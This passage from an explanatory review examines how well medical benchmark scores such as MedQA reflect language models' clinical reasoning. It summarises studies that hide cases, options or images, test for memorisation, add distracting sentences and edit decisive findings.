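
Exam boards can usually assume that their questions are new to students, but we can't assume that a benchmark question is new to a model. Exam boards watch for leaked questions, whereas MedQA's questions came from public websites, and the dataset itself has been public for years. A student can't easily memorise tens of thousands of questions and answers, so learning to reason from cases is the more practical way to pass. A model can store far more text, so memory is a much more plausible explanation of its correct answer than of a student's.

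The benefits of careful question writing carry over only partly to MedQA, whose US questions have not necessarily gone through NBME's reviews. The MedQA team also deleted one wrong option at random, which may have removed the most tempting one. In the Guillain-Barré question, deleting polio would matter little, but deleting a close alternative could make the correct answer stand out.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested whether assumptions behind human exams hold for models. They took questions that models had already answered correctly, from MedQA, the professional medicine part of MMLU and two other sets, and changed the form of the task but not the medical problem. They tested eight models, sampling questions separately for the five large and three small ones. If a model had applied its knowledge the first time, it should have been right again.

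When Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, the large models mostly kept their correct answers but the small ones often didn't. They conclude that the small models had memorised answers. The small models did better when they had to judge answers true or false instead of choosing from a list, which suggests that they had the knowledge but had been relying on a shortcut instead. Most large models were also fairly consistent on that task, though hiding the alternatives lowered the scores of some, including OpenAI's o1.

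Every model did badly when Wen and colleagues removed the correct option. The models often picked a wrong answer even when "None of the above" was on the list. When only the instructions mentioned that every option might be wrong, most models were consistent less than 40% of the time. The researchers consider this dangerous because a doctor may consult a model when none of the suggested diagnoses is right.

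That result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. NBME tells writers to avoid "None of the above" in questions that require judgement, because knowledgeable candidates can't tell how good an option has to be to count as correct. Wrong options in these exams are often partly right, so a question that asks for the *most likely* diagnosis still has a most likely option after the best one is removed, and it is reasonable to choose it. Wen and colleagues expected people to do well on the altered questions but did not test this. Their models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent. However, the study used only questions that several models had answered correctly, which favours easy questions and probably makes the models look more consistent than they are.

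Doctors also face other assessments that a benchmark doesn't include, so developers have to add their own. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google did this early on in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023). They reported record scores for their model Flan-PaLM on all four benchmarks, including 67.6% on MedQA. Because they thought accuracy too limited a measure, they also had clinicians rate its written answers to 140 health questions for qualities including comprehension, recall and reasoning. The clinicians judged that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. They rated 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers as potentially harmful, compared with 5.7% of the clinicians' answers.

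The exact figures matter little now, because today's models are far better than Flan-PaLM and a single clinician rated each answer. The ratings did reveal faults that the model's record exam scores had hidden. But the 140 questions were the kind that the public asks about their health, without the long patient cases of MedQA, so even this broader assessment could not show whether the model had used a patient's details.

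## How do models score when the case or the options are taken away?

Partial-input tests remove the clinical case, remove the options, or replace only the correct option with something else. A drop in accuracy without the case shows that the model was using it, but a model that does worse without the options may still have been using the case.

### Hiding the case

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions in both multiple-choice and free-response versions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B while masking more and more of the question text, until only the options were left in the multiple-choice version. At that point the models' multiple-choice scores averaged 6.7 percentage points above chance, and GPT-4o scored 37.3%. If every question had four options, the other two models averaged about 29%, compared with 25%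 for guessing. Free-response scores fell almost to zero.

The options alone help a model somewhat, but far too little to explain a high score. If GPT-4o does about as well on the unmasked questions as GPT-4 did on MedQA (86.1%), hiding the text lowered its score by 49 points and so changed at least 49 of every 100 answers. Full masking also hides the final question, but in exams like these that is often a stock phrase such as "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", so most of the loss probably comes from hiding the case. Even so, a single telling phrase in the case could be enough for a model to answer correctly.

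PubMedQA has a simpler version of this test. The 2024 benchmark MIRAGE removed the study abstract from each PubMedQA question, so systems had to search for the evidence themselves. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested five models on these questions, first from memory alone and then with several search systems. The last column of the table shows results for the paper's own system, which searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work repeatedly until it judges the evidence sufficient.

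| Model | MedQA, from memory | PubMedQA without abstract, from memory | PubMedQA without abstract, with repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.5% | 38.4% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.9% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 76.9% | 47.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.1% | 40.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-4.0 Flash | 50.4% | 40.0% | 51.2% |

With the abstract, the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored between 74.8% and 81.6%. These models are mostly newer than the ones in the table, and none are the same, so the comparison is rough, but even the lowest score is 21 points above Kimi K2's. Answering from memory, all five models in the table did worse than a program that always answers "yes", which would get about 55%. Perhaps they lacked evidence and often chose "maybe", which is rarely the keyed answer. None of them reached 60% even with repeated searching.

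PubMedQA does well on this test because a model cannot score near 80% without using the abstract, or at least a revealing phrase from it.

MedMCQA questions rarely include a patient case, so the only thing to hide is the question itself. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, did this by pairing each question with the options of a different question. The system tested is much simpler than a chat model. A language model turns the question and each option into lists of numbers, two small trained components compare them, and the system picks the closest option. The best version answered 46.0% of questions correctly, but accuracy fell to chance with the mismatched pairs.

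A companion test measured how well a system could score without reading the question. In MedMCQA, 64.5% of the training questions share their answer text with at least one other. A system that always picks the option that was most often correct in training scores 28.1%, compared with 25.0% by chance.

These results show that the question affects this kind of system's performance, but they don't carry over well to chat models. Mantha's system scores each option separately, so it can't use clues that depend on comparing them, such as one option being longer than the rest or three resembling each other. A chat model reads all four options together and could use such clues.

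### Hiding the image

Some medical questions come with a scan or photograph. When Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept the text but removed the images in *The Illusion of Readiness*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On questions from *JAMA* it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so the text alone is enough to answer many of those.

They then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of them correctly without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 3.4%, because it usually refused to answer, which seems the more sensible response. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%. GPT-5 must have been getting clues from the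 original wrong options, perhaps as in the local anaesthetic question, where they were variations on the right answer. It may also have remembered some of the original lists of options.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen model set-ups on six sets of image questions. The average score was 62.6% with the complete question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. They also measured the effect of individual clues by editing the options without changing the medical content. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options similar in length and specificity lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and the models switched mostly to the wrong options that Wang and colleagues had rewritten.

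They then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of these clues, on which models score 5.2% without the image. This is far below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text misleads models, so the score is not a fair estimate of how much models depend on images in general.

### Hiding the options

In the largest recent test of this kind, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, once with the answer options and once without. Without the options, each model wrote its own answer, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether it matched the answer key. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them.

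| Questions | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |

Hiding the options also separated GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which tied on MedQA with the options but scored 76.5% and 70.2% without them. It reversed the order of some other models. Qwen 3.5 9B scored higher on MedQA than GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's small open model, with the options (91.9% to 85.3%) but lower without them (55.2% to 62.0%). A hospital choosing between these two to run on its own computers, based on these scores, would pick a different model depending on which test it used.

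Luna's 76.5% matters as much as the fall in score, because Luna saw no options and so could not have eliminated weak ones or recognised the right one. It answered about three-quarters of MedQA questions correctly from the case and the question, or from memory. But a model that matches a familiar phrase to a disease can write the disease's name as easily as it can pick it from a list.

Removing the options from FreeMedQA also lowered human scores, by 22.3 points, compared with 39.4 points for the three models that Singh and colleagues tested. Part of the models' drop must therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of recalling an answer instead of recognising it. The 17-point difference is better evidence that the models relied on the options more than people do.

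The size of the fall also varies a great deal between studies. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports two rounds of testing on 191 practice questions for the UK licensing exam. In the first round, GPT-4 got 168 right with options and 130 without, a fall of 20 percentage points. In the second, it got 179 and 156, a fall of 12. GPT-4 is much weaker than the best of the twelve models tested in 2026, yet its score fell much less. The choice of questions and the strictness of the marking probably have a large effect on the size of the fall.

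### How much of the fall comes from the questions?

Many multiple-choice questions were not written to be answered without their options. For example, "Which of the following is not a feature of this disease?" has an unlimited number of correct answers without the list. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe no step that removed such questions before the test, so some of the 31-point fall is due to the questions rather than the models.

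Mantha's counts suggest that, as a rough estimate, up to 1,100 of MedMCQA's 4,183 validation questions (26%) may need their options. The estimate adds two groups. Mantha dropped 341 questions, either as duplicates or because an option made sense only beside the others, such as "all of the above". Of the 3,842 that remained, 19.8% contained a word like "except", "not" or "least".

If the models scored zero on all of these questions without options, and did as well on them as on the rest with options, these questions would account for 0.26 × 76.3 ≈ 20 of the 35.6 points lost on MedMCQA. Accuracy on the other 74% would still have fallen from 76.3% to 40.7 ÷ 0.74 = 55%. The estimate could be off in either direction, because some questions containing "not" make sense without options, and some with no such word don't, like one in the sample that asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth.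 But questions that don't make sense without options probably caused about half of the fall on MedMCQA.

MedQA is harder to settle. Most of its questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a next step, which a doctor could give without a list of options, but there may be several good answers. For the 67-year-old smoker in MedQA, the answer key gives an abdominal ultrasound. A doctor who couldn't see the options might well suggest a low-dose CT scan of his lungs, which US guidelines also recommend for heavy smokers of his age, and that answer would count as wrong. This problem doesn't arise when the options are shown, because the lung scan isn't one of them.

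An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 49. This is good evidence that the judge could tell whether an answer matched the key, but not that the key was the only good answer.

Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from models reasoning less when they had no options to compare. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode for the multiple-choice questions, and in their cost records it used about 5,700 tokens per question there but only about 530 without options. The other models' totals also shrank. These totals include the prompt, which was longer in the multiple-choice version, so they aren't an exact measure of how much each model wrote. Still, the three models whose totals shrank most, by about nine-tenths, also lost the most accuracy, between 37 and 40 points. They were Qwen 3.5 9B and Google's two medical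 models, MedGemma 4B and 27B.

Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that training on medical data makes models rely more on the options. The token counts are also consistent with the MedGemma models reasoning through the multiple-choice questions but answering the open-ended ones with little reasoning. Running both versions of the questions with the same amount of reasoning would show which explanation is right.

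Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, chose which questions to change more carefully. They collected over 38,000 questions from Polish medical, dental, pharmacy and laboratory exams and hid the options only where a filter judged that the question could stand alone. They altered others in different ways, such as requiring the model to name every true statement in a list when the original question offered combinations of statements as options. The score of the best of 21 models, Qwen3.5 122B, still fell by 28.4 points on the English versions and 31 on the Polish ones. Those figures combine the effects of all the changes, not just hiding the options, but they suggest that scores still fall substantially when questions are screened more carefully.

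Even after this filter, medical experts who marked a sample of 1,200 free-text answers threw out 167 because the question was invalid. Of the 743 answers with usable marks, the experts accepted 220 and the model acting as judge accepted 270. The judge's leniency would raise the scores without options and so make the fall look smaller than it was. A senior physician reviewed the disagreements and found that some answers fitted a reasonable reading of the question that the answer key did not cover, while others were right but less specific than the key.

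Together, the three studies make it hard to give a single figure for how much models depend on the answer options. For the strongest models on MedQA, the fall of 18 to 25 points probably overstates this dependence.

### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", leaving the case and the wrong options unchanged. In their example, the correct option was originally "Reassurance". A model that has worked out that the patient needs only reassurance should notice that this option is missing and choose the new one.

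Wen and colleagues ran a similar test but did not establish whether one of the remaining options was still a fair answer. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check every altered question and kept only the 68 on which "None of the other answers" was clearly right. Nearly a third of the questions failed that check, so scores from versions of this test without one deserve some suspicion.

All six models did worse on the altered questions.

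| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each got between 18 and 25 fewer questions right. The article's text and table are inconsistent about which of them dropped the most. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell the least, are the two models trained to reason at length before answering. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's 9-point drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

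Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should score the same on both versions, and that a drop points to pattern matching. This seems too strong, because a model may have learned that options like "None of the other answers" are seldom correct in exams. It could then reason well about the patient and still avoid the right option. Medical students might do the same, but the study has no human comparison. The results are much more informative about the weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, lost nearly half of its correct answers, and a mild reluctance to choose an unusual option hardly seems enough to explain losses that large.

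The test also can't distinguish a model that memorized the answer to this question from one that worked it out. With "Reassurance" missing from the options, either model will choose "None of the other answers". DeepSeek-R1's 57 correct answers are therefore good evidence that it didn't need to see the right option, but not that it used the case.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. The reasoning models' scores fell the least, and most leading models now reason before they answer, so current systems would probably do better.

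### Have the models seen the questions before?

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. It is very plausible here, because MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA were all public by 2022 and the oldest of the twelve models in the 2026 study came out in July 2024. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of memorization in the models' output.

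Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The judge then decided whether the new question tested the same thing as the original. The wording did not have to match, and accepted questions shared on average only about 18% of the original's words, with rarer words counting for more. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3% of the questions, and the best, Qwen 3.7 Plus, rebuilt 26.8%.

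Models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% on the others, a difference of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the difference was 14.5 points. Models that rebuilt more questions also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.87. Taken alone, these results suggest that the models were relying on memory.

The same data also support a strong counterargument. For each of the twelve models, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't rebuild. The table shows the models that were best and worst at rebuilding questions.

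| Share of all questions | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt and answered correctly | 25.2% | 6.9% |
| Rebuilt and answered wrongly | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Not rebuilt but answered correctly | 64.4% | 55.9% |
| Not rebuilt and answered wrongly | 8.8% | 34.8% |

If Qwen 3.7 Plus had done no better on the rebuilt questions than on the others, its accuracy would have been 88.0% instead of 89.6%. The same calculation lowers the accuracy of each of the twelve models by 0.9 to 1.8 points, so doing better on the rebuilt questions adds very little to the scores.

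A model may be able to rebuild a question from its options without having memorized it, because the options often reveal the subject. An option naming the gene SOD1, for example, suggests a question about ALS, the disease the gene is best known for. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 120 rebuilt questions with their options and the originals in two runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is fairly weak, because the models that rebuilt the questions had been told to keep them short and not to invent patient details, so distinctive details were unlikely to appear.

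Comparing different models on the same question gives a better argument. If memory explained the 7.4 points, a model that could rebuild a particular question should answer it correctly more often than a model that couldn't. Nananukul and Kejriwal found no reliable difference (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The 7.4 points probably arise because some questions are easier, both to answer and to guess from their options.

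They also tested directly for memorised wording. Each model received the first half of 180 questions and had to complete them, sometimes given the benchmark's name and sometimes told only that the text was a medical exam question. A model that had memorised the questions should do better when given the name. The completions overlapped with the real text almost equally in both conditions, at 22.4 and 22.3 on a 100-point scale. Of 2,160 completions in each condition, only 10 came close to the original wording with the name and 4 without it. Lasik and colleagues likewise report little evidence of contamination in the Polish exams.

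The evidence for GPT-4, an older model, is less reassuring. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a 2024 test that hid one wrong option from each MMLU question and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time. Wrong options are hard to work out from knowledge of the subject because a question could have many, though some follow an obvious pattern, such as a sequence of numbers. The test covered all of MMLU, so the rate for its medical subjects may differ.

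None of these tests can detect a model that recognises a MedQA question only when it sees the full text. Such a model might be unable to rebuild the case from the four options or finish it word for word, but still be more likely to choose the keyed option when shown the whole question. A cleaner test would compare a model's accuracy on old questions with its accuracy on equally hard ones written after its training ended. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that benchmarks report such scores separately, but their own questions were all public well before the models they tested.

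## Do answers respond properly when the case is changed?

Hiding the whole case shows only whether a model needs it. To find out which details the model uses, researchers change a few and leave the rest alone. A good reader of cases changes their answer when a decisive detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

A question in NBME's guide describes a 32-year-old man with worsening weakness and no reflexes, and the correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. If he were 36, the answer should stay the same. If his reflexes were normal and his weakness came on with effort and eased with rest, the best answer would be myasthenia gravis, another of the options.

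Researchers need to check both that a model changes its answer when a decisive detail changes and that it keeps its answer when an irrelevant one does. Neither check is enough alone, because a model that ignores every case will always keep its answer, and a model that answers at random will often change it. The four benchmarks check neither, because each question appears in only one version. Researchers have to write the second version themselves, and the hard part is making sure they know its correct answer.

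### Adding a sentence that should not matter

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a test that adds one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. GPT-4o wrote these short sentences, each using a medical term from one of the wrong options but having no clinical value. Some use the term in a non-medical sense, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". Others attach it to a bystander, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

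In one question, a six-year-old boy has had painful, frequent urination for two days, and his urine is red. The candidate has to identify the kind of virus responsible. An added sentence jokingly compares the plot of a mystery novel to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a crucial hint and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, even though it noted that the virus it had in mind doesn't usually infect the urinary tract.

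The team tested commercial models, general-purpose open models, and open models with extra medical training. The table shows the average fall in accuracy for each group.

| Models | Term used in a non-medical sense | Term attached to a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Open, medical | 10.0% | 9.0% |

Individual models' scores fell by 1.3% to 17.9%. Models that did better on the original questions also lost less, and the most robust were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both of which reason before they answer.

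Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect. Medical training made no clear difference overall, and its effect varied even between models built on the same base. Meerkat, a medical version of Llama 3 8B, was less affected by irrelevant information than the original, but UltraMedical, another medical version, was not.

Retrieval, which means searching reference works and adding passages from them to the question, often lowered accuracy. When Vishwanath and colleagues added passages from the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine* to the original MedQA questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 10.3% to a rise of 1.9%. Even in a reliable textbook, a passage on the right subject may lack the fact that a question needs, as often happened when Jin and colleagues searched textbooks for MedQA.

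These results are weaker evidence of poor clinical reading than they seem. Exam writers don't include jokes about DNA without a reason, so a candidate might reasonably wonder whether one is a clue. GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" suggests that it was solving an exam question rather than assessing the boy. Vishwanath and colleagues report no human scores on the altered questions, so we don't know how many students would be misled in the same way.

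RABBITS (2024) swapped the brand and generic names of drugs in MedQA and MedMCQA questions, for example replacing "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol". Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%, even though the drugs were the same.

### Finding the distracting sentence and blocking it

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models for a way to cancel the effect of a distracting sentence without knowing in advance which sentence it is. The team first made a harder version of MedQA, called MedQA-TD. For each MedQA question, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight sentences per wrong option, and the team kept the one that pushed that model furthest towards a wrong answer. Two PhD students in epidemiology read 100 of the altered questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the right answer.

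Adding the sentence "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" made Llama 3.1 8B switch from the correct answer, smudge cells, to teardrop cells. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

The method, also called EXCISE, works in five steps:

1. The model reads the question and gives each option a raw score. Its lead, *m*, is the score of its first choice minus the score of its second.
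2. EXCISE blocks each sentence of the case in turn. A model builds up its reading of a text by letting each word draw on earlier words, a mechanism called attention. Blocking sentence *i* stops later words from drawing on it. EXCISE then measures the lead again for the same two options, which gives *m*ᵢ. The sentence's influence is *a*ᵢ = *m* − *m*ᵢ.
3. EXCISE picks the sentence with the greatest influence.
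4. It checks whether that sentence fits the case. The model reads the sentence alone and then the rest of the case alone, and EXCISE compares the internal numbers that the model computes for each. This gives a similarity, *c*ᵢ. The misfit is *d*ᵢ = (*c̄* − *c*ᵢ) ÷ σ, where *c̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities for the other sentences.
5. If the misfit is above a threshold, EXCISE blocks the sentence and takes the new answer. Otherwise the original answer stands.

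Suppose the model scores teardrop cells 1.5 higher than smudge cells, but scores smudge cells 0.5 higher once EXCISE blocks the sentence about the parrot. Then *m*ᵢ is −0.5, and the sentence's influence is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. If no other sentence has as much influence, and this one fits the case much worse than the others do, EXCISE blocks it and the model answers correctly.

The table gives accuracy before and after EXCISE for the three models that Hong and colleagues tested most fully.

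| Model | MedQA, unaltered | MedDistractQA | MedQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% → 61.7% | 50.3% → 61.0% | 33.7% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 59.6% | 54.5% → 59.5% | 40.7% → 57.4% |
| Llama 3 Meerkat 8B | 63.0% → 61.5% | 53.9% → 61.4% | 37.7% → 59.2% |

Without the fourth step, accuracy on unaltered questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points, because the most influential sentence in an ordinary question is often an important finding. The drop also means that in at least 8 of every 100 MedQA questions, a single sentence of the case determined whether the answer was right. So even small models that score about 62% use some of the case.

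Hong and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which shows why a test needs both properties. They switched off a fixed set of attention components that earlier research had linked to distraction. Average accuracy on MedQA-TD rose from 40.8% to 58.8%, but when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, the same change cut accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. The models were now avoiding whichever option the sentence suggested. Blocking the sentence itself gave about 65% accuracy in both cases, close to the score with no added sentence.

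MedQA-TD exaggerates how easily an added sentence misleads models, since each question includes the most harmful of up to 24 sentences. All nine open models that Hong and colleagues tested on it lost 19 to 32 points, compared with 7 to 13 on MedDistractQA. The models also lost points mostly on questions where they were already unsure. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the added sentence flipped 57% to 78% of the correct answers that had the narrowest lead over the option the sentence favoured, but only 10% to 25% of those with the widest lead.

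EXCISE needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT or Claude. It also assumes that a sentence that fits badly is irrelevant, which might not hold for real patients, because the odd detail is sometimes the decisive one. EXCISE lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the professional medicine part of MMLU by 4.0 points.

### Rewording a case and adding old records

Most patients have old records unrelated to their current problem. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) added up to five such reports to chest X-ray tasks. MedGemma 1.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. The strongest models therefore seem to handle realistic irrelevant records much better than the MedDistractQA results might suggest.

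Patients also describe the same illness in very different words. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote the complaint and history of 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including very polite, anxious, dialect and poorly educated versions, without changing the clinical facts. Eight models diagnosed every version three times, in Chinese and in English. In Chinese, the style made little difference to accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9% on its worst style and 99.1% on its best, a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was 0.7 points for Claude Fable 5.2, whose best score was 98.2%, and 1.1 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose best was 97.8%.

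Running each version three times was a good decision, because models can give different answers to the same case. Gemini 4 Carbon gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in only 92.0% of cases. Attributing every changed answer to an edit would therefore count some of this variation as an effect of the edit. When Xia compared Gemini's answers to the neutral and poorly educated versions, the wording of the diagnosis differed in 22 of the 400 cases. That is about what repetition alone would produce, and all 22 differed only in detail.

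Xia also found that a poorly chosen measure can show an effect that isn't real. One common method measures the share of key terms from the record that reappear in the answer. That share fell from 37.1% for neutral versions to 30.3% for versions with poorly educated patients. The drop came from models repeating the patient's own phrase, "a heavy pressure in the chest", where the list of terms had "retrosternal crushing pain", rather than from models losing information. Xia's preferred measure compares whole answers, but it also counts shared words, so it isn't a true test of meaning either, and the stable diagnoses are stronger evidence.

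The cases covered 35 common conditions with typical symptoms, and models that score 98% on them are unlikely to change their answers when the case is changed. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested less clear-cut decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, needs to see someone, or needs a test or referral. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more colourful or more hesitant. They gave the cases to ten physicians and five older models. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the physicians, but its score fell by 10 points when the tone became colourful.

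Rewriting a case in more colourful language might also change its medical content, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average, Llama 3.3 70B lost 3.5, Qwen2.5 32B lost 13.0 and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison favours them because the cases were chosen for their stable verdicts. The models' losses are still hard to justify, since the physicians' majority advice had not changed.

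MedGemma 27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but lost only 1.3 points when the cases were changed, and the most accurate of these models was not the most stable.

A flawed edit can also make models look worse than they are. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions, and the answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. But their program used the age of 45 whenever it failed to find an age in the expected place, so one question described a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". It's hard to say what a sensible answer would be. The team also ran the medical models on a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so some answers would have changed even without the edits.

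### Changing a decisive finding

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether models can identify which details an answer depends on. Six models each answered the 150 questions. For each question, the model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a different option correct, and answer the rewritten question. An attempt was valid if the model's answer changed to that option and an automated judge rated the change plausible and small. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid.

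In one valid edit, MedGemma 27B changed a case so that a different answer became correct. The patient is a 50 kg man with a suspected blood clot in the lung. The question gives a volume of 60 mL/kg and a target heparin concentration of 0.5 units/mL, so his dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma made 3,000 units correct by changing his weight to 100 kg. It had the highest rate of valid edits, 63.3%, and the highest accuracy, 87.1%. A DeepSeek-R1 model had 81.6% accuracy, but its rate of valid edits was only 10.0%.

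The 672 invalid attempts are less damning than they first appear. In 385 of them, the model made a plausible change to the case but its answer stayed the same. In one, the patient is a 24-year-old man with signs of Crohn's disease, and GPT-4o mini tried to change the answer by making him a woman. This was a poor edit, but the model then correctly kept its answer, which is, if anything, slight evidence that it read the case well.

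Some of the targets were also nearly impossible, because the program picked the first option that differed from the model's answer. For the man with Crohn's disease, that option was a finding more typical of ulcerative colitis, so a good edit would have had to change the location and depth of the inflammation as well as its pattern. The judge might well have rejected such an edit as too large, as it did 175 others. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, did most of the judging, and no clinician checked the results.

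Having a model answer a case that someone else has edited is a better test of reading. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases from DDXPlus, a large set of computer-generated patients covering 49 diseases. They picked patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable and had a language model turn each record into a first-person story. A model then wrote a second version of each story, replacing the findings that favoured the original disease with findings typical of the other disease and leaving the rest unchanged. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them.

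Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems. They report how often a system diagnosed the first version correctly, how often it got both versions right, and how often it stuck to the old diagnosis after the edit. From those figures one can work out what happened to the diagnoses that were right at first:

| Model | First version right | Then kept the old diagnosis | Then switched to the new one | Then gave some other diagnosis |
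|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the cases in the first column. When the decisive findings changed, GPT-5 moved to the new diagnosis less than a third of the time and kept the old one about half the time. This is what one would expect from a model that matches the general look of a case to a familiar disease.

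Scores on the first version of the cases were probably low because the patients chosen had two almost equally likely diagnoses. But that makes the failure to switch harder to explain, since replacing the findings on one side should then have been enough to change the answer. Edited cases were also kept only if at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 agreed that they now pointed to the new disease. So models that could usually recognise the new diagnosis when it was proposed often failed to reach it on their own.

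The cases are artificial, though, and the edits may have left traces of the old disease that would make a doctor hesitate too. Chen and colleagues report no score for doctors diagnosing the edited cases without help. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Even so, MedEinst is the strongest evidence in this section that a model can give a correct diagnosis without depending on the findings that justify it.

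Numbers in a hospital record are easier to edit cleanly than narrative. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changes a single vital sign, or the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, in discharge notes from intensive care, then checks whether a model's predictions of death and length of stay change. This isolates one detail, but the edited patient never existed and has no known outcome, so a researcher can judge whether the prediction moved in a sensible direction but not whether it was right.

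### Adding documents and claims that are false

A model also has to decide how far to trust what it reads. It should follow a PubMedQA abstract even if the result is surprising, but it should not follow a false claim in a patient's notes. A model that learns only to follow the text will do well on PubMedQA and badly with the notes. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which the evidence presented "toaster" as a medical intervention. After about six mentions, a small Qwen model's internal representation of the word was that of a real treatment.

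*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) used real web pages to measure how much models trust the documents they are given. It contains 920 pairs of documents, and the two in each pair give opposite answers to one of 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. The models had to answer yes or no when given no document, the correct one, the incorrect one, or both in either order.

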